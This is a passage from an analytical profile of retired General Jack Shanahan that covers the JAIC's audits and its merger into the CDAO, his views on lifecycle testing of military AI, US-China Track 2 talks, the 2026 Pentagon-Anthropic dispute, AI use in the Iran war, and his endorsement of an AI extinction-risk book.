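Shanahan also told the senators that every Maven algorithm had gone through "rigorous and disciplined" testing before it reached the field. That claim is hard to reconcile with the disappointing first deployment in Somalia, unless he meant that the team tested the software carefully and deployed it knowing it had faults.

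Better discipline alone would not have solved the problem. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that existing methods of testing were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially where a failure could endanger people. Mathematical proofs of safety did not work for large systems, and simulations could miss important features of the real world. Some companies monitored their AI as it ran and switched it off if something went wrong, but this might not be possible in combat.

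### What outside reviewers found

RAND's study appeared in December 2019. The team conducted 59 interviews inside the department and others with people in other federal agencies, companies and universities. It judged that the department was "significantly challenged" in every area it examined, from organisation to data and talent.

In the study, RAND mostly blamed the department for the JAIC's difficulties. The department's leaders had given the JAIC a huge task but not the visibility, authority or long-term funding to carry it out, and many of the people RAND interviewed did not understand what the JAIC was for. RAND recommended that the department give its AI organisations authority and resources to match their responsibilities, and that the JAIC write a five-year plan with measurable goals. Shanahan had given no numbers when Heinrich asked him how Congress should measure the JAIC. He had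 said that it should deliver useful products within about a year, and that after two years people could begin to ask whether it was changing the department.

Shanahan had commissioned the study, and its main recommendation would have strengthened his own organisation, which is a reason for some caution. But the Inspector General reached similar conclusions in June 2020 and was more critical of the JAIC itself, finding that it had "taken few steps" to develop rules and standards for AI across the department. The JAIC had concentrated on hiring staff, starting its national projects and adopting the ethical principles, and it was going to miss a March 2020 deadline for the remaining work.

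Progress on the common foundation was particularly disappointing. Tarraf and colleagues reported that the JAIC had begun work on it, but the DoD Office of Inspector General found that, as of March 2020, the JAIC had taken no steps towards the central store of data and tools that the department's AI strategy required, and had no timetable for it. Perhaps the JAIC had started some of the technical groundwork, but teams elsewhere still had no shared store to use. This was a serious gap because Shanahan's whole plan depended on each project making the next one easier.

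Deasy replied to the audit on Shanahan's behalf. He said it did not fully reflect what the JAIC had done over the previous year and pointed to a new implementation plan with a senior steering group and nine subcommittees. He agreed to create the central store and to review the department's AI projects twice a year.

The argument about how to define AI remained unsettled. The auditors wanted one standard definition so that the department could count its AI projects. Deasy said the steering group had agreed to use the definition in the 2018 strategy, and he cited RAND's view that imposing a single definition would probably be neither feasible nor helpful. The auditors answered that nobody had told the components about this decision. The auditors had the stronger argument, because a $15 million threshold for AI projects is difficult to enforce without a definition, even one that may be too crude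 to guide research.

### Retirement and the merger

Shanahan left the JAIC in June 2020 and retired from the Air Force that year. Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's first chief technology officer, served as acting director until Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps took over in October.

Breaking Defense had predicted that Congress would consider RAND's advice to strengthen the JAIC. In the defence law for fiscal 2021, Congress gave the JAIC advantages that Shanahan never had as director. It moved the JAIC out from under the Chief Information Officer, made its director report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and gave it limited power to award its own contracts.

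The JAIC lasted only about a year longer in this form. In 2022 the department merged it with the office of the Chief Data Officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

The merger did not fix the problems RAND had described. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made seven recommendations, including more complete AI strategies and clearer responsibilities for working together, and the department agreed with all of them. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* later found that the CDAO was overdue with both its AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's newer AI strategy. The JAIC had very similar delays, which suggests that Shanahan's leadership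 was not the main cause of them.

In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023), which he submitted to a Senate forum that December, Shanahan called the merger "a laudable initiative" but said it was time to review the CDAO's purpose. He wanted the department to reconsider how the office divided its effort between integrating technology itself and providing the tools that the services and combatant commands needed to use AI. However it did so, he thought the office should give priority to the combatant commands' most important problems.

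## What has he done and argued since retiring?

After leaving the Air Force, Shanahan returned to university and finished a master's degree in international studies at North Carolina State University in 2022. He joined the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in September 2021 to study how armed forces could adopt reliable and secure AI (CNAS, 2021). He also advises the defence panel of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another think tank, and is a non-resident fellow at a Johns Hopkins institute that studies America and China.

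He has sat on several expert committees, mostly about safety and testing. A National Academies committee studied how the Air Force should test AI, and one at the engineering body IEEE works on the safety of autonomous weapons. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, he also belongs to the institute's executive committee on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as a temporary government employee.

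His business clients are harder to identify. CNAS's *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* describes him as a consultant on AI for national security but names no clients. The investment firm Insight Partners and the defence contractor CACI have published biographies of him, but neither lists a post for him at the company. He spoke at Insight's 2025 conference, which may be his only connection to the firm. His clients matter because he wants the Pentagon to spend much more on AI and to look to commercial companies first, and some clients could profit if it did. Nothing suggests that a client has shaped his advice, but outsiders cannot check this.

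### The case for moving faster

In his December 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Shanahan said the Department of Defense was moving faster on AI than when Maven began but still struggled to get beyond individual projects. He blamed industrial-age bureaucracies designed to buy hardware. He and Nand Mulchandani, his former chief technology officer at the JAIC, had written *Software-Defined Warfare*, which applied the software industry's methods to the department's computer systems. Shanahan told the senators that AI would never work at scale until the department modernised those systems, especially how it managed data. The JAIC's trouble with its common foundation supports his view.

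He also wanted "bigger AI bets". Small-business grants had paid for some fairly successful pilot projects, but overall funding did not match what the department's leaders said about AI. He wanted the armed services to include AI in their established weapons programmes as early as possible. Maven had deliberately started outside such programmes, but Shanahan now said adding AI to an older system as a "sidecar" had inherent limits.

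His main evidence for urgency was the war in Ukraine. He argued that the side that adapted fastest, including by updating software and AI models in the field, stood to gain an advantage. He did not expect AI to replace older weapons. The department, he argued, would need both AI and Javelin anti-tank missiles, and even AI in the Javelins.

Shanahan rejected the idea that the United States had already lost an AI race to China, whose military he thought had similar trouble putting AI into wide use. In Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), he and Kevin Frazier argued that AI, unlike building a nuclear weapon or landing on the moon, has no clear endpoint. They described a long effort to get useful tools into classrooms, factories and start-ups as well as onto battlefields. On this view, a country can fall behind by adopting AI slowly even if its laboratories are ahead.

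### Testing for the whole life of a system

Shanahan told the forum that the United States "cannot afford to slow down", but also that testing must continue throughout an AI system's life. He warned that rivalry between the United States and China could lead both to rush out technology that was "untested, unproven, and potentially unsafe". He thought the department could both move quickly and test its systems by putting out a basic version, keeping developers, testers and users in constant contact, and trying new technology in exercises and wargames.

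AI changes too quickly for the old way of testing. In April 2025 he gave the example of the Distributed Common Ground System, the intelligence network he once oversaw. It received upgrades in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several rounds of tests. AI updates might come in "hours and days, not months and years", he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Skipping the updates would not help, because a stale or corrupted model could be worse than no AI. The problem is especially awkward with an underwater drone, because its model gets worse as the drone meets new conditions, and engineers may have no way to reach it.

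Others shared this view. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the report of a committee that included Shanahan, repeated a call by the National Security Commission for continuous testing, from a system's first requirements through its maintenance, with monitoring while it runs.

In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, Shanahan (2025) turned the idea into a plan for weapons and other autonomous systems. He wanted the department to prove that a system works before fielding it, and long before removing people from its decisions. Independent teams should attack it to find its weaknesses, and operators should know its limits, how it fails, and when and how to step in. He also wanted the department to measure whether people are ready to use it, because troops had often made up for badly designed equipment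 through sheer effort but could not count on doing so with AI.

One of his rules, "No first use in combat", was that the military should never try out an advanced AI system for the first time in a real fight. Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, did not follow such a strict rule. Part of the difference is that Maven's software only assisted analysts, while the paper is mostly about systems that could kill without further human intervention. But the rule covers advanced AI in general, and in the same paper he also urges the department to "embrace field to learn principles". The rule and this advice are compatible only if exercises are realistic enough to expose the faults that combat would.

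He does not think testing can remove every danger. He calls the problems of controlling AI, understanding how it reaches its answers and deciding who is accountable "persistent features of the technology". Commanders must therefore judge how much risk is acceptable, and they are likely to accept more if they think China is about to overtake the United States.

### The unofficial talks with China

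Shanahan's response to that pressure is to recommend talking to the Chinese. He told the Senate forum that each country was convinced, often by exaggerated claims, that the other was rapidly building military AI. He recommended both official talks (Track 1) and unofficial talks between experts and former officials (Track 2). By then he had been attending Track 2 talks for about three years.

When Shanahan joined the talks around 2020, participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. He said the two sides had been "talking past each other" until they wrote their definitions down. Even a simple word like "system" might become "platform" in Chinese.

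In one role-play, a faulty algorithm caused one imaginary country's weapon to hit another's aircraft, killing the pilot. The participants quickly realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the first country could show how carefully it had prepared and tested the weapon. A former senior American official said this persuaded the Chinese to go beyond broad principles. The group then discussed testing standards and how a country might investigate such an accident in a way its rival could trust. In May 2024 the Americans went to Thailand hoping to finish the proposed standards, and planned to discuss AI and chemical and biological weapons next.

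Another participant, also anonymous, claimed that without Track 2, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. That is plausible, because former officials brief their old colleagues after Track 2 meetings, but the participant was judging the influence of talks they had taken part in.

The participants know the objections. The former official assumed that somebody on the Chinese side was there to collect intelligence, but did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing. Some exchanges were discouraging. A Chinese official once proposed a 75 percent safety level and asked whether the result would be "One dead American?", though he may have been joking. Shanahan said he understood the pessimists and could be cynical himself, but thought it was worth trying.

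A more serious doubt is whether the governments want limits at all. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, notes that both the United States and China refused to sign a joint declaration at an international summit on military AI in Spain. Hiebert calls it "magical thinking" to expect great powers to give up technology that serves their interests. That criticism is aimed at official diplomacy, but Track 2 talks can achieve little unless officials eventually act on them. In Track 2's favour, testing standards and accident investigations should be easier to agree on than a ban, because they do not require anyone to give up a weapon.

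In mid-2026 Shanahan described continuing Chinese suspicion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. He said his Chinese counterparts had heard so much about American AI in the war with Iran that they assumed the United States would use it everywhere, including in nuclear systems. The Americans told them this was wrong, but, he said, "the headlines are the headlines".

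### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 Shanahan sided with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, against his old department. Anthropic had won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and the department had accepted its restrictions on how the military could use the models. In January 2026, a new AI strategy memo required the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts within 180 days. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen links this to the department's wish to outpace China. According to the memo, moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

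Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in doing either, and that such surveillance was illegal. The department wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes" because it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions or put critical operations at risk. Anthropic said the proposed contract would have let the department ignore the safeguards "at will". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department might declare it a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for foreign adversaries.

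O'Brien (2026) reports in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* that, the day before the deadline, Shanahan acknowledged on social media that people might expect him to back the Pentagon after his experience with Google and Maven. But he wrote that he was "sympathetic to Anthropic's position", more so than he had been to Google's in 2018. Claude was already widely used across the government, including on classified work. He called the company's limits "reasonable" and said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were "not ready for prime time in national security settings".

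Google's protesters had wanted their company to stay out of military work, while Anthropic was already doing such work and wanted to rule out two uses. Shanahan could therefore agree with Anthropic without changing his mind about Maven. His sympathy does not settle who should make such decisions, though, and the Pentagon had a point that it is strange for a supplier to set rules for an army. Rosen argues that company contracts are no substitute for proper laws and oversight, but also that the department could simply have ended the contract or asked for new bids.

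Shanahan was blunter about weapons in a post that Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. He wrote that no language model "in its current form" should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". He was judging the models of February 2026. In his 2023 statement he allowed that AI might control weapons under conditions set by humans, and he has never said that it must not. He has also pointed out that Pentagon policy does not forbid it. The policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and two senior reviews of weapons that choose their own targets.

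He does not appear to have changed that judgement. More than three months later, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he wanted a period of experimentation before the military used the most advanced models for anything related to combat or intelligence analysis. He was not convinced that anyone was independently evaluating them first. He liked about 80 percent of the strategy but was angry about a line in the January memo requiring models that provide "objective truth", which he said no such model could do.

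Anthropic did not give way, and the Pentagon formally declared it a supply chain risk on 4 March. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" wording but reportedly negotiated safeguards, including one against directing fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models, including everything on the Maven Smart System (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court, and Michael expected the federal appeals court in Washington to rule within a month or two.

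### AI in the war with Iran

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the deadline, and used Claude within the Maven Smart System. Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations that the system drew on 170 sources of information and that its core function was still to detect, classify and track objects, as it had been when Maven began. He was unsure how much of the rest was AI and how much was ordinary software for combining data.

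He worried most about the pace of targeting. Software may help find a target, but a senior commander still has to approve the strike, sometimes within minutes. If leaders keep demanding more targets, people may start "rubber-stamping" whatever the machine finds. He was also unimpressed by boasts of hitting a thousand targets a day, and thought the right ten might be enough.

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that a strike on the first day of the war hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Shanahan doubted that AI was the cause. He guessed that the site was already in a target database as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that people had failed to notice the school. He admitted that he had few facts and was relying on instinct from 36 years in uniform. He thought AI might have prevented the mistake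 by checking the target against public maps.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who was on the same panel, thought the pace mattered no matter who had made the error. A thousand strikes in a day would leave little more than a minute for each decision if reviewers took them one after another. Teams can work in parallel, so they may have had longer for each decision, but Shanahan shared Feldstein's concern. Both men wanted the military to study how well the targeting systems had performed. Shanahan said the study must compare people alone, machines alone and the two together, a comparison Maven had lacked in 2017.

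His objections to the war went beyond AI. On ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* in May, he called the operation "bereft of strategic thought" because he could not tell what it was meant to achieve. He had heard the phrase from former Defense Secretary James Mattis. But he defended the earlier American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres made him question plans to build so much AI infrastructure in the Middle East.

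### Could AI kill everyone?

Shanahan endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. His endorsement is a little surprising because in 2017 he thought that broad AI, able to handle many kinds of task, was far off.

In the endorsement, which Marcus also reprinted, Shanahan said he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", but conceded that this might be "a failure of imagination on my part". He said AI was advancing so fast that there was "no better time" to guard against the worst outcomes, and that the authors' proposals for global safeguards deserved serious consideration.

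Shanahan's expectations about AI had clearly changed. In his 2025 paper on autonomy, he wrote that military AI was moving from recognising objects to reasoning, and that from 2026 it would increasingly act with little human supervision. It is less clear that he had become much more worried about extinction, since his 2017 remark was about how soon broad AI would arrive rather than what it might do. A few sentences recommending a book are also weak evidence of anyone's considered view. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, which would be hard to reconcile with his insistence that the United States cannot slow down. Shanahan called their proposals worth considering but did not say he would adopt them.
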